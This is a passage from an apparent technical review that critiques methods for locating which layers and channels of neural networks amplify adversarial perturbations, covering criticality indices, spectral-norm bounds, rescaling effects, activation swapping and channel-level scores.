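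Nasir and colleagues nonetheless take a high LVS to mean that the layer itself strongly amplifies the perturbation, but in their own measurements the second hidden layer slightly reduced the shift in relative terms. After 20 epochs of training, the score was 0.1247 for the first hidden layer and 0.1140 for the second, so the second layer's input moved by 12.5% of its length and its activations by 11.4%. The first layer may also have reduced the relative shift, because the input features have unit variance and the budget is 0.3, which lets an attack move a typical input by up to about 30% of its length.

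Panda tested the interpretation of ANS by setting random units to zero in different layers of VGG-19. In layers 5 and 7, which had the highest scores, this sharply lowered accuracy on adversarial inputs. In layers 15 and 17, which had low scores, accuracy was still 31% and 28% after Panda removed 99.99% of the units. However, removing units from a layer that the classifier relies on can lower accuracy on any input. The test therefore shows that the network needs layers 5 and 7 more than layers 15 and 17, but it doesn't show that the perturbation grows in layers 5 and 7.

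All these scores also require the clean input for comparison. Nasir and colleagues propose flagging an input as adversarial when its LVS exceeds a threshold, but a deployed system receives only one version of each input, so it cannot compute the score.

### The criticality index

To separate a layer's own effect from what it inherits, one can divide the shift after the layer by the shift before it. Gopal and colleagues do this in CLAT, their method for retraining selected layers. They first define the weakness of the activations after layer i:

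W(Fᵢ) = (1/Nᵢ) · E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)‖ ]

Fᵢ(x) denotes the activations after layer i, Nᵢ is their number, and E is the average over inputs. The criticality index is the ratio of successive weaknesses:

Cᵢ = W(Fᵢ) / W(Fᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a network has four layers with weaknesses 0.02, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.10. The indices of layers 2 to 4 are then 1.5, 4 and 0.83, so layer 3 is the critical one. Layer 4 has the second-highest weakness but an index below 1, because its input shifted more than its output.

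Gopal and colleagues set C₁ = W(F₁) for the first layer, so the product of the indices up to any layer equals the weakness after that layer, as in 0.02 × 1.5 × 4 × 0.83 ≈ 0.10. They present this as a sanity check, but it holds for any list of positive numbers, because each index's denominator cancels the previous index's numerator. It does not show that the indices measure what each layer contributes.

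The definition of C₁ also puts the first layer on a different scale from the others. In the example, its index is 0.02, which ranks it last. With the budget of 0.03 that Gopal and colleagues use, an attack that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount gives the input a weakness of 0.00054. Dividing by the weakness of the input, as is done for every other layer, would raise the first layer's index to 37, by far the highest.

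In the published rankings for CIFAR-10, layer 1 is among the top five in four of six networks. This is hard to explain with the formula. The first layer of VGG-19 has 65,536 activations on CIFAR-10, so its index would reach 1 only if pixel changes of 0.03 moved a typical activation by 256. The rankings probably come from a calculation that normalises the first layer differently.

Dividing by Nᵢ affects later layers too. If N activations each move by a, the length of the shift is a√N, and dividing by N gives a/√N. The weakness is therefore lower in larger layers even when every activation moves by the same amount, and layers that shrink the grid get higher indices. In the small digit network described earlier, the first pooling step reduces 1,568 activations to 392. If the typical movement per activation stays the same, the index of this step is 2, whereas dividing by √N would give an index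 of 1.

The index assumes that each layer receives only the output of the previous one, which is not true in networks with shortcuts. In DenseNet-121, one of the networks Gopal and colleagues tested, a layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Dividing by the previous layer's weakness alone therefore leaves some of the inherited shift in the index.

### One perturbation for all layers

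Taken literally, the definition of weakness requires a separate attack on every layer, to find the perturbation that moves its activations the most. Gopal and colleagues instead run PGD once against the network's output and use the resulting δ for all layers. This can only underestimate each layer's weakness, but it can make the ratio between two layers too high or too low. If δ moves layer 2 much less than the worst case would, but layer 3 almost as much, the index of layer 3 comes out too high.

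Besides speed, the shortcut has the advantage of following a single perturbation that an attacker would actually use. The result describes that attack's route through the network, and another attack could take a different route.

The index needs little data. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, Gopal and colleagues computed it with batches of 10, 30, 50 and 100 images. The top four layers were 39, 14, 1 and 3 every time, and the fifth was layer 88, 89 or 90. When they repeated the computation more than 1,000 times for each network with randomly chosen images, the list of critical layers changed in under 5% of cases, usually by one layer. Computing the index on a batch of ten images took 2.6 seconds, compared with 67 seconds for one epoch of adversarial training.

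The list is stable across different choices of images, but it changes when the network's weights change. As CLAT retrained DenseNet-121, the top five layers went from 39, 14, 1, 3 and 88 at epoch 70 to 1, 5, 88, 2 and 15 at epoch 90. Some change is expected, because CLAT lowers the indices of the layers it selects. A small sampling error also doesn't rule out systematic errors, such as the one from dividing by N, which are the same in every batch.

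### The spectral-norm bound

The weights of a layer limit how much it can amplify any shift. A fully connected or convolutional layer multiplies its input by a matrix A and adds a bias, which cancels when one subtracts the clean activations from the adversarial ones. The spectral norm σ(A) is the largest factor by which A can lengthen any vector. ReLUs and max-pooling never increase distances, so

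‖Δhᵢ‖ ≤ σ(Aᵢ) · ‖Δhᵢ₋₁‖

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) derived this bound and computed it for each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states that for any chain of such layers, the product of the layers' bounds is a bound for the whole network. For AlexNet, this product is about 790,000.

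A number this large does not mean that any input comes close to this amplification. To reach it, the shift would have to arrive at every layer in exactly the direction that the layer stretches most. The 2013 paper notes that large bounds do not prove that adversarial inputs exist, while sufficiently small ones rule them out. Nasir and colleagues overlook the role of direction when they write that a layer whose spectral norm exceeds one amplifies the incoming perturbation. A layer that multiplies one activation by 5 and another by 0.1 has a spectral norm of 5, but it shrinks any shift in the second activation tenfold.

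A measured amplification ratio, ‖Δhᵢ‖ / ‖Δhᵢ₋₁‖, approaches the worst case from below. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, point out that such a ratio is a lower bound on the layer's local Lipschitz constant, the largest amplification possible for inputs near the given one. The true worst case lies between the measured ratio and the spectral norm. The criticality index fits into the same inequality once one undoes the division by N:

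Cᵢ ≤ (Nᵢ₋₁ / Nᵢ) · σ(Aᵢ)

If all layers in the four-layer example have the same size, the index of 4 implies that layer 3 has a spectral norm of at least 4.

### Rescaling a layer changes the ratios

Amplification ratios can change even when the network's function doesn't, and a better attack can't fix this weakness. Multiplying the weights and biases of layer 2 in a ReLU network by 5 makes its activations five times as large, because ReLU(5z) = 5 ReLU(z). If we then divide layer 3's weights by 5 and leave its biases alone, layer 3 and all later layers compute the same activations as before. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this rescaling among the known ways to change a network's weights without changing its function.

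The two versions give the same output for every input, so they have the same adversarial inputs, but their criticality indices differ. For the last column of the table, suppose the lengths of the original network's clean activations, also divided by N, are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Layer | Weakness | Index | Weakness, rescaled | Index, rescaled | Relative shift, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
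| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The critical layer is now layer 2 instead of layer 3, and any factor above about 1.63 would have made the same change. The spectral norms of single layers are just as arbitrary. Layer 2's norm rises fivefold and layer 3's falls to a fifth, leaving only their product unchanged.

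Rescaling doesn't change relative shift, because the factor of 5 appears in both ‖h' − h‖ and ‖h‖ and cancels. Relative shift still includes inherited shift, which is why layer 4 has the highest value here. Dividing each layer's relative shift by the previous layer's corrects for both rescaling and inherited shift. In this example, the ratios for layers 2 to 4 are 1.5, 3.3 and 1.25 both before and after rescaling, so layer 3 remains the highest. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a study of numerical precision, similarly defines a whole network's amplification as the relative change in the logits divided by the relative change in the input.

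Rescaling a whole layer leaves the relative shift unchanged, but rescaling a single unit can change it. *Path-SGD* (2015) uses the fact that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant doesn't change the network's function. For example, if a layer has two activations of 1 and an attack moves them by 0.1 and 0.5, the relative shift is 0.36. Rescaling the first unit by 10 makes the activations 10 and 1 and the changes 1 and 0.5. The relative shift falls to 0.11 because the first activation, which moves less relative to its size, now dominates the measurement.

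### How far normalisation layers fix the scale

Many modern networks contain layers that control the scale of activations. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts each channel's mean over a batch and divides by its standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying the weights just before it by a positive constant therefore doesn't change its output. If the trick above were applied to those weights, the normalisation would cancel the factor of 5.

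In practice, however, batch normalisation also multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Multiplying both by 5 makes the activations after the next ReLU five times as large. If the following convolution has its own batch normalisation, that cancels the factor without any change to the convolution's weights, but the weakness at the layer in between is still five times as large. The scale of the activations therefore depends on training. The learned scales usually start at 1, and the closer together they stay, the more comparable the criticality indices are. Reporting the length of the clean activations beside each index would show whether the scales stayed close.

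Activations recorded between a convolution and its batch normalisation are the least informative. Adding a large constant to a channel there has no effect on the output, because the normalisation subtracts it, but the constant lengthens h and so makes even the relative shift look small. The spectral norm of the convolution is also incomplete, because after training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which can enlarge a shift. Nasir and colleagues' inequality omits this number, although their network uses batch normalisation.

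Layer normalisation, common in transformers, fixes the scale more firmly by normalising each activation vector with that vector's own mean and standard deviation. Before the learned scale is applied, every vector of N numbers therefore has length √N, so absolute and relative shift differ only by that constant. Residual networks also constrain the scale, because they add each block's result to its input, and rescaling a single block's output would change the function. Ratios between block outputs are therefore safer than ratios between layers inside a block.

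Another solution is to compare each ratio with what harmless changes produce at the same layer. Yun and colleagues divide the squared shift by the number of activations, which avoids the size effect in CLAT's formula, and take the ratio between successive layers. They set a limit for each layer using random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. Rescaling a layer multiplies its ratio and its limit by the same factor, so it doesn't affect whether the ratio exceeds the limit. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, at least one layer exceeded its limit for 87.5% of attacked inputs and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. Part of this gap may come from the choice of harmless changes, because a flipped image starts much further from the original than an adversarial one, which leaves its shift less room to grow across layers.

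Yun and colleagues also report that, on average, the largest ratio makes up 70% of the sum over all layers, which they take as evidence that attacks grow at only a few places. The 70% figure uses the ratios without the limits, so it depends on scale. In the four-layer example, with layers of equal size, the largest of the three squared ratios makes up 84% of their sum in the original network and 98% in the rescaled one.

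## Isolating one layer's contribution to the output change

A large activation shift may not change the output much. In *PASA-KV*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how far adversarial image patches moved the attention keys and values at each layer of a 30-layer robot-control model. Keys determine which parts of the image the model attends to, and values determine what information it takes from them. The correlation between the size of the shift and how badly the robot then performed was 0.32 for keys and 0.53 for values. Finding out what a shift at one layer does to the output requires changing that layer's activations and running the rest of the network on the result.

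### Why swapping a whole layer cannot rank layers

The simplest intervention is a swap, which replaces activations in one forward pass with those recorded in another. Suppose we run the clean input, overwrite h with the adversarial activations h' at the cut, and let the later layers finish. In a plain feedforward network, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, the result is

g_B(h') = g_B(g_A(x')) = f(x')

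Replacing all of a layer's clean activations with its adversarial ones produces the full adversarial output, whichever layer is chosen. In a 20-layer network, swapping at each layer in turn therefore gives the same KL divergence 20 times. The opposite swap is just as uninformative, because g_B(h) = f(x) restores the clean output at every layer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapped activations already include the effects of all earlier layers.

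The identity is still useful for checking code. If a whole-layer swap fails to reproduce f(x'), something else differs between the two runs, such as the dropout mask.

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave language models maths problems with typos and swapped in hidden states from the correctly spelled versions, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-8B, the swap corrected the most failures at layer 1 and fewer at late layers. A complete swap would have corrected every failure at every layer, so these swaps must have left some of the perturbed computation in place. Even swapping all layers at once corrected only 90% of failures in Llama-3-8B and 60% in Gemma-2-9B.

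One possible reason is that these models write long answers, and each new token draws on stored results from every layer. If a swap covers only the problem text, the layers before the cut still supply perturbed results. A later cut leaves more of these layers, so recovery would fall with depth regardless of how much each layer contributes.

Labiosa and colleagues also found that layers with larger shifts recovered fewer failures, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.88 in the two models that passed their quality check. In Llama-3-8B, the shift grows with depth, so incomplete swaps alone could produce a negative correlation. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

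### Injecting a perturbation of fixed size

Another design leaves the input clean and adds a perturbation at the cut:

h̃ = h + ρ‖h‖u

S(ρ) = KL( p ‖ softmax(g_B(h̃)) )

Here u is a unit vector and ρ is the relative size of the perturbation, for example 0.1. The layers before the cut compute the same values as on the clean input, so they pass on no shift. The score therefore measures the combined sensitivity of all the layers after the cut, and a fragile layer 12 can raise the score at every cut before it.

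Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, injected random noise into a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had a tenth of the length of the layer's input, and its relative size shrank rapidly in the layers above. They define the noise sensitivity of a stretch of network M at x as

ψ(M, x) = E[ ‖M(x + η‖x‖) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖² ]

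where η is Gaussian noise. For a single matrix, this equals ‖M‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖², where ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries. Consider again a layer that multiplies one activation by 5 and another by 0.1. If the clean signal lies entirely in the first activation, ψ is about 1. If it lies in the second, ψ is 2,501. Trained networks resist random noise because their signals tend to lie in directions that the layers amplify, while the noise spreads over all directions.

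*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) argues, by contrast, that a perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers after it. Both claims can be true. If a layer multiplies the length of the noise by three and the length of the signal by ten, the noise grows in absolute terms but falls to 30% of its former size relative to the signal.

Random noise also greatly understates what an attacker could do at the same layer. Let Q be the matrix J_Bᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J_B from the small-perturbation formula, λ its largest eigenvalue and N the number of activations. The average KL divergence over random directions and the worst-case divergence are approximately

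random: ρ²‖h‖² · trace(Q) / 2N

worst case: ρ²‖h‖² · λ / 2

With ten classes, Q has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so its trace is at most 9λ, and the worst direction is at least N/9 times as harmful as a random direction is on average. This ratio is at least 1,800 for the 16,384 activations in the first layer of Coppola and Lee's ResNet-20, but the bound is only about 7 for a layer with 64 activations. Random injections can therefore make large layers look safer because the noise spreads over more activations.

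Comparing layers at several values of ρ is safer than using one, because a single value could fall on a plateau at one layer, where the output hardly changes as the perturbation grows, and beyond the plateau at another. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) adds vectors of length 0 to 101 at layer 6, where two real activation vectors are about 82 apart on average, and plots the average KL divergence over two million tokens. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) uses the Euclidean distance after the final layer instead, because KL curves tend to hide plateaus.

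### Worst-case injections and unreachable states

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, looked for the worst injection by running PGD on the activations at the cut instead of the pixels. They set the budget at layer i from the shift that ordinary input attacks cause there:

εᵢ ∝ average over x of ‖hᵢ(x') − hᵢ(x)‖∞

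They measured accuracy, though one could also maximise KL divergence. In adversarially trained networks, the layers after the cut were less robust to attacks injected at the cut than the whole network was to attacks on its input. Because the budget is based on the measured shift, this score combines how far attacks move a layer with how sensitive the later layers are. But the budget is generous, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change in any activation, while the injected attack may change all of them by that much at once.

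Injecting noise into a layer may produce many activation states that no permitted input can produce. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) explains that a small input change δ moves the activations by about J_A δ, where J_A is the Jacobian of the layers before the cut. Small changes to a CIFAR-10 image can therefore move the 16,384 activations in ResNet-20's first layer in at most 3,072 independent directions, one for each input value. On average, no more than 19% of a random injection's squared length lies in those directions, and the pixel budget restricts the reachable states further. Noise added after a ReLU can also make activations negative, which no input can do.

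Kumari and colleagues tested an attack that first finds a harmful perturbation at a hidden layer and then searches for an input that would produce it. On CIFAR-10, this left accuracy at 47.46%, compared with 47.41% under ordinary ten-step PGD. If inputs could easily produce the harmful hidden states, the attack should have lowered accuracy much more than PGD did, although the search may have missed some of those inputs.

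*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes noise that stays closer to reachable states. The method records the differences h' − h that modified inputs cause, computes their covariance, and draws Gaussian noise with the same covariance, scaled to a fixed variance per activation. The paper uses this noise to retrain later layers, but it would also work for scoring. The noise is larger in directions where modified inputs move the layer more, but the covariance is computed over many images, so these directions may not suit the image being tested.

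Gradients give an approximation that takes less computation. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) multiplies the gradient of the loss at a layer by the layer's activations. As a dot product, this is the rate at which the loss changes when all activations grow by the same percentage, so it approximates an injection along h. The paper then takes the absolute difference between the scores for clean and adversarial inputs. This difference is zero for a layer that has the same strong influence on both, even if the layer passes on all the damage.

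For a whole layer, the gradient multiplied by the shift h' − h approximates the change in loss from swapping that layer. This change is the same at every layer because of the swap identity, so any differences in the product between layers are approximation error.

### Output measures tested on rounding noise

Población-Criado, Garcia-Gasulla and Quinones (2026), in *RAMP*, tested 13 output measures to find which best identifies layers sensitive to quantization, the storage of a network's numbers at lower precision. They converted one layer at a time to 8-bit integers, left the others at full precision, and compared the network's outputs before and after. The noise here is rounding error, not an adversarial perturbation. It arises at the chosen layer, so the swap identity does not apply.

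They then took the 10%, 20% and 30% of layers that lost the most accuracy when quantized, and counted how many of them each measure also ranked in its top 10%, 20% or 30%. These are averages over four image classifiers:

| Measure | Basis | Average share found |
|---|---|---|
| JS divergence | output distributions | 76.6% |
| KL divergence | output distributions | 76.6% |
| mean squared error | logits | 70.4% |
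| HAWQ-V2 | Hessian, the curvature of the loss | 50.9% |

Random guessing would find about 20%. JS and KL had identical results for every network and threshold, as expected, since the two are nearly proportional for small changes. Población-Criado and colleagues acknowledge that output measures have a built-in advantage because accuracy depends on the same logits. But the difference also mattered when they quantized many layers together. Across eight combinations of network and processor, selecting layers by JS never reduced accuracy by more than 15 points, while selecting them by the Hessian measure reduced it by more than that in four.

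These results support using JS or KL to measure the effect of a single-layer intervention. They don't show which layers are vulnerable to attack, because rounding errors are not aimed at the directions to which later layers are most sensitive.

### Swapping one block's contribution in a residual network

Residual networks allow a swap that leaves part of the clean computation in place. Each block adds its result to a running sum, often called the residual stream:

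hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + bₗ, where bₗ = Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

We can record b'ₗ, the block's result in the adversarial run, and add it to the clean stream:

Sₗ = KL( p ‖ softmax(g_B(hₗ₋₁ + b'ₗ)) )

The shortcut still carries clean activations, so different blocks can get different scores. The sum hₗ₋₁ + b'ₗ may again be a state that no input produces, and swapping a single channel has the same problem.

To see what the score includes, suppose the stream is a single number and there are two blocks, F₁(h) = 3h − 2 and F₂(h) = h/2. On a clean input of 1, both blocks add 1 and the final value is 3. An attack raises the input to 1.1, so the blocks add 1.3 and 1.2, and the final value is 3.6.

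| Swapped into the clean run | Rise in final value | Rise with later blocks held at clean values |
|---|---|---|
| result of block 1 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| result of block 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| whole stream after block 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The 0.45 for block 1 includes 0.15 that block 2 adds in response. Holding block 2 at its clean value removes this indirect effect. The direct effects of 0.3 and 0.2, plus the 0.1 that the shortcut carries from the input, then add up to the full 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a more general technique, path patching, which lets a swap affect only one chosen later component.

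The direct effect still doesn't separate a block's own weakness from the shift it inherits. Block 2 has a direct effect of 0.2 although it only halves the shift that reaches it. The shifts add up exactly in the residual stream but not in the KL divergence, and only if each block's output is simply added to the stream. In many residual networks, a ReLU follows each addition, so the sum is no longer exact.

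Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, made such swaps in GPT-2. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time. Attention heads are parallel parts of a transformer layer, each of which adds its own result to the stream. Chan and colleagues put a head's clean output into the perturbed run and calculated

recovery = 100% × (O_swapped − O_perturbed) / (O_clean − O_perturbed)

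where O is an output measure such as the loss. The average loss was 3.92 on clean text and 8.57 after they replaced 30% of the tokens at random. A swap that lowered it to 8.10 would therefore recover about 10%. The ratio becomes unstable when the perturbation barely changed the output, because the denominator is then close to zero. Swaps also need matching positions in the two runs, so Chan and colleagues used only perturbations that keep the number of tokens the same. Image classifiers meet this condition automatically, because x and x' have the same pixels in the same places.

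### What the two directions of swapping show

Putting adversarial activations into the clean run shows whether they are sufficient to cause the error, and replacing them with clean activations in the adversarial run shows whether they are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same tests in terms of the correct behaviour, so for them the first shows whether the clean activations are necessary to maintain that behaviour, and the second shows whether they are sufficient to restore it.

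The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 logit, and an attack works through two blocks that each reduce the lead by the same amount. The table shows what happens when we swap just one of them:

| Reduction per block | Adversarial into clean | Clean into adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | lead 0.4, still correct | lead 0.4, correct again |
| 1.5 | lead −0.5, now wrong | lead −0.5, still wrong |

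In the first row, both blocks are necessary for the error but neither is sufficient. In the second, each block is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. Swapping in only one direction and checking only the label would miss both blocks in one of these cases.

The difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect class avoids this problem here, because each block accounts for half of the change in both rows and both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this difference to accuracy for exploratory work, but they warn that a swap can improve it simply by damaging the network, since general damage tends to weaken a confident wrong answer. KL divergence from the clean output responds more to small repairs than to small disturbances, so its values for the two directions are not directly comparable.

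In language models, other components can also compensate for a swap. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. In that case, a swap would show only the remaining 30%.

### Filtering the perturbation out between layers

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, use the whole layer's activations but don't pass them straight to the later layers. For each layer, they train a generator that turns the activations into an image. The training rewards images that look like real data and that the classifier labels as it did the original input. At test time, they run an adversarial input up to layer i, generate an image x̂ᵢ from the activations there, and feed that image through the whole classifier:

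x̂ᵢ = G(C(gᵢ(x')))

Vulᵢ = Accᵢ₋₁ − Accᵢ

Here gᵢ is the network up to layer i, C compresses the activations, G is the generator, and Accᵢ is the classifier's accuracy on the generated images. For the first layer, the score is 1 − Acc₁. A natural-looking image should contain no adversarial noise that could affect later layers. It should keep only the changes in content that have happened by layer i, such as a 0 that has turned into a 6. The drop in accuracy from layer i − 1 to layer i is then the damage that layer i adds.

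Zheng and colleagues tested two networks on MNIST under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3. One had ordinary training and the other adversarial training:

| Layer | Accuracy, ordinary | Vulnerability, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Vulnerability, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convolution 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| convolution 2 | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| convolution 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
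| convolution 4 | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
| fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
| fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

In the ordinary network, the first two convolutions account for 73.7 of the 96.5 points lost. The first layer's score is the least certain because the formula assumes 100% accuracy before that layer, so the score includes any errors the generator introduces there. The generator is also a neural network, and perturbed activations may cause it to make errors. Training another generator directly on the input pixels would show how much of the first layer's 47.4 points comes from the filter.

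The last layer's negative score, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the generator's imperfect match to real images, gives a rough idea of the noise. Differences of about half a point are therefore hard to interpret, and three of the seven layers in the adversarially trained network have differences of about that size.

They suggest that a layer is vulnerable when it loses information. Convolutions 2 and 4 include max-pooling, which keeps one value in four, and the attack changed which value was kept in 40.9% of cases at the first pooling step and 18.1% at the second. To test the idea, they replaced max-pooling with average pooling and repeated the adversarial training. Robust accuracy on MNIST rose from 89.33% to 91.56% under 40-step PGD and from 81.98% to 87.48% under 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by 1.3 points for a VGG16 and 1.6 points for a WideResNet.

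The MNIST gain of 2.2 points under 40-step PGD is close to the combined score of 2.4 for the two convolutions with pooling. This is encouraging, but average pooling may help for reasons unrelated to the scores. A stronger test would also change a layer with a low score, such as convolution 3, and check that robust accuracy hardly improves.

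## Measuring the effect of individual channels

Swapping a whole layer produces the same output whichever layer is chosen, but swapping only some of its channels leaves the others at their clean values, so scores can differ between channels. The simplest channel scores involve no swap and only compare activations from the clean and adversarial passes.

### Neuron sensitivity

*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* treats each channel as a neuron and scores it by how much its activations change on average. For channel m with d activations,

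σ(m) = average over inputs of ‖h_m(x) − h_m(x')‖₁ / d

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. If a channel has four activations and an attack changes them by 0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.5, its sensitivity is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The score is an absolute distance, so rescaling a channel can change it without changing what the network computes.

The paper's main result is that channels whose activations change a lot under attack also tend to contribute more to the wrong class. In the layer just before the logits, a channel's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by the weight that links it to that class. For attacks that steered a VGG-16 towards a chosen wrong class on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution to that class averaged 0.428 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target classes.

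This moderate correlation is hard to interpret because the contribution is calculated from the adversarial activation rather than the change in activation. A channel with an activation of 3 on both inputs could count as a large contributor even though the attack didn't change it. Multiplying the weight by the change, a' − a, would give the exact shift in the logit.

The paper also scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels, and compared the result with scaling down the same number of other channels. At a multiplier of 0.95, clean accuracy was similar in both cases, but the network with weakened sensitive channels was more robust. At about 0.7, that network could no longer classify even clean images, while the other still could. The network therefore relies on its sensitive channels for ordinary classification too.

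Channel rankings in later layers also depend on which class the attacker targets. Across ten target classes, the most sensitive channels were largely the same in early layers but differed in late ones. A ranking averaged over many targets could miss a late-layer channel that matters for only one of them.

### The overlap ratio

A second approach asks which channels are active, not how far they move. Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FGAA*, average each channel over its grid and count it as active if this average is at least e⁻², or about 13.5%, of the largest one in the layer. If A(x) is the set of active channels, the overlap ratio is

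OR = |A(x) ∩ A(x')| / |A(x) ∪ A(x')|

Suppose four channels have clean averages of 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and adversarial averages of 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The first three are active on the clean input, and the first, third and fourth on the adversarial one. All four are active on at least one input and two are active on both, so the ratio is 0.5. The ratio describes the whole layer, but comparing the two sets of active channels shows which ones switched on or off. The ratio misses changes in how strongly a channel responds if the channel stays active, and averaging over the grid hides any change in where it responds.

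In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the ratio at the layer before the logits. Kuang and colleagues compared several defences and conclude that a higher ratio goes with higher robustness. Their own defence, which adds modules that reweight activations, has consistently high ratios, but its robustness figures are doubtful. The defended network classified 86.62% of images correctly under a C&W attack and 86.19% with no attack. A properly working attack would not raise accuracy, so this suggests gradient masking. When they aimed PGD at the first added module, accuracy fell from 62.18% to 40.92%, which is below the 45.50% or more that they report for ordinary adversarial training under PGD. They also report the undefended network's robust accuracy as 49.50% in the text but 0% in the table.

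### Swapping chosen channels

Neither score shows what a channel's shift does to the output. Coppola and Lee measure this with a method they call Adversarial Intervention. They run the clean input up to the cut and record h, do the same with the adversarial input to get h', and choose a set Φ of channels to swap. A mask m is 0 for the channels in Φ and 1 for all others, and it covers each channel's whole grid. The mixed activations are

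h^Φ = m · h + (1 − m) · h'

The channels in Φ now have their adversarial values and the rest their clean ones. The later layers, g_B, then compute logits from this mixture. Two scores compare the result with the clean run, the average effect on logits (AEL) and the average effect on accuracy (AEA):

AEL(Φ) = E ‖g_B(h^Φ) − g_B(h)‖₂

AEA(Φ) = 1 − accuracy with h^Φ

Coppola and Lee use only test images that the network classifies correctly, so accuracy before the swap is 100% and AEA is the share of images that the network misclassifies after the swap.

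For a fixed k, the score of channel j is the average effect of swapping a set of k channels, taken over all such sets that contain j. With k = 3, a layer with 16 channels has 560 such sets, and each channel belongs to 105 of them. With k = 1, the score is the effect of swapping the channel alone. With k = 16, the swap covers the whole layer, so every channel gets the same score.

Coppola and Lee tried sets of every size on their two networks with 16 channels, which took 65,535 sets per network. This tested both directions of swapping, although they describe only one, because replacing 15 of 16 clean channels with adversarial ones is the same as putting one clean channel into the adversarial run. For their third network, which has 32 channels in its first layer, they stopped at sets of four, for a total of 41,448 sets. Testing every size would have taken more than four billion.

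### A few channels are enough

The three networks were trained in the ordinary way, and Coppola and Lee examined only the first convolutional layer of each. They generated the adversarial inputs with Auto-PGD, the self-tuning form of PGD in AutoAttack, using perturbations of up to 0.30 for the digits and 8/255 for the colour images.

| Data | Network | Channels | Clean accuracy | Largest losses of accuracy |
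|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s and 7s from MNIST | 4 convolutional layers | 16 | 98.92% | small for one channel, over 70 points for some sets of seven |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 92.27% | up to 19 points for one channel, over 90 for some triples |
| Imagenette, ten classes from ImageNet | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 96.07% | over 50 points for some sets of four |

On CIFAR-10, swapping some sets of three channels broke the network almost completely (the paper's introduction gives a loss of 98% for the worst), but most of the 560 sets had little effect. The channels with the largest average effect in sets of three also had the largest effect alone. When seven channels were swapped, most sets did a lot of damage, but a few still did almost none.

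A small share of the first layer's channels can thus carry enough of the perturbation to cause nearly all the errors. The later layers may amplify the shift in those channels, so the rest of the network may be vulnerable too.

In the digit network, by contrast, no single channel mattered much, and serious errors appeared only when nearly half the channels were adversarial. Coppola and Lee suggest that its channels hold redundant information, so the clean ones can make up for a few perturbed ones. Testing channels one at a time would have shown little effect in this layer, even though an attack on the input fooled the network on every image.

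Coppola and Lee tested whether the differences between channels were due to chance by comparing the triples that contain one channel but not another with those that contain the second but not the first. Each group has 91 triples, and the difference was statistically significant for the top and bottom channels. But the two groups use the same 91 pairs of partner channels, and all the measurements come from one trained network, so the test cannot establish whether the channels would differ as much after another training run. The experiments also do not cover deeper layers or adversarially trained networks, where the effect might be spread more evenly.

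### The ranking under three attacks

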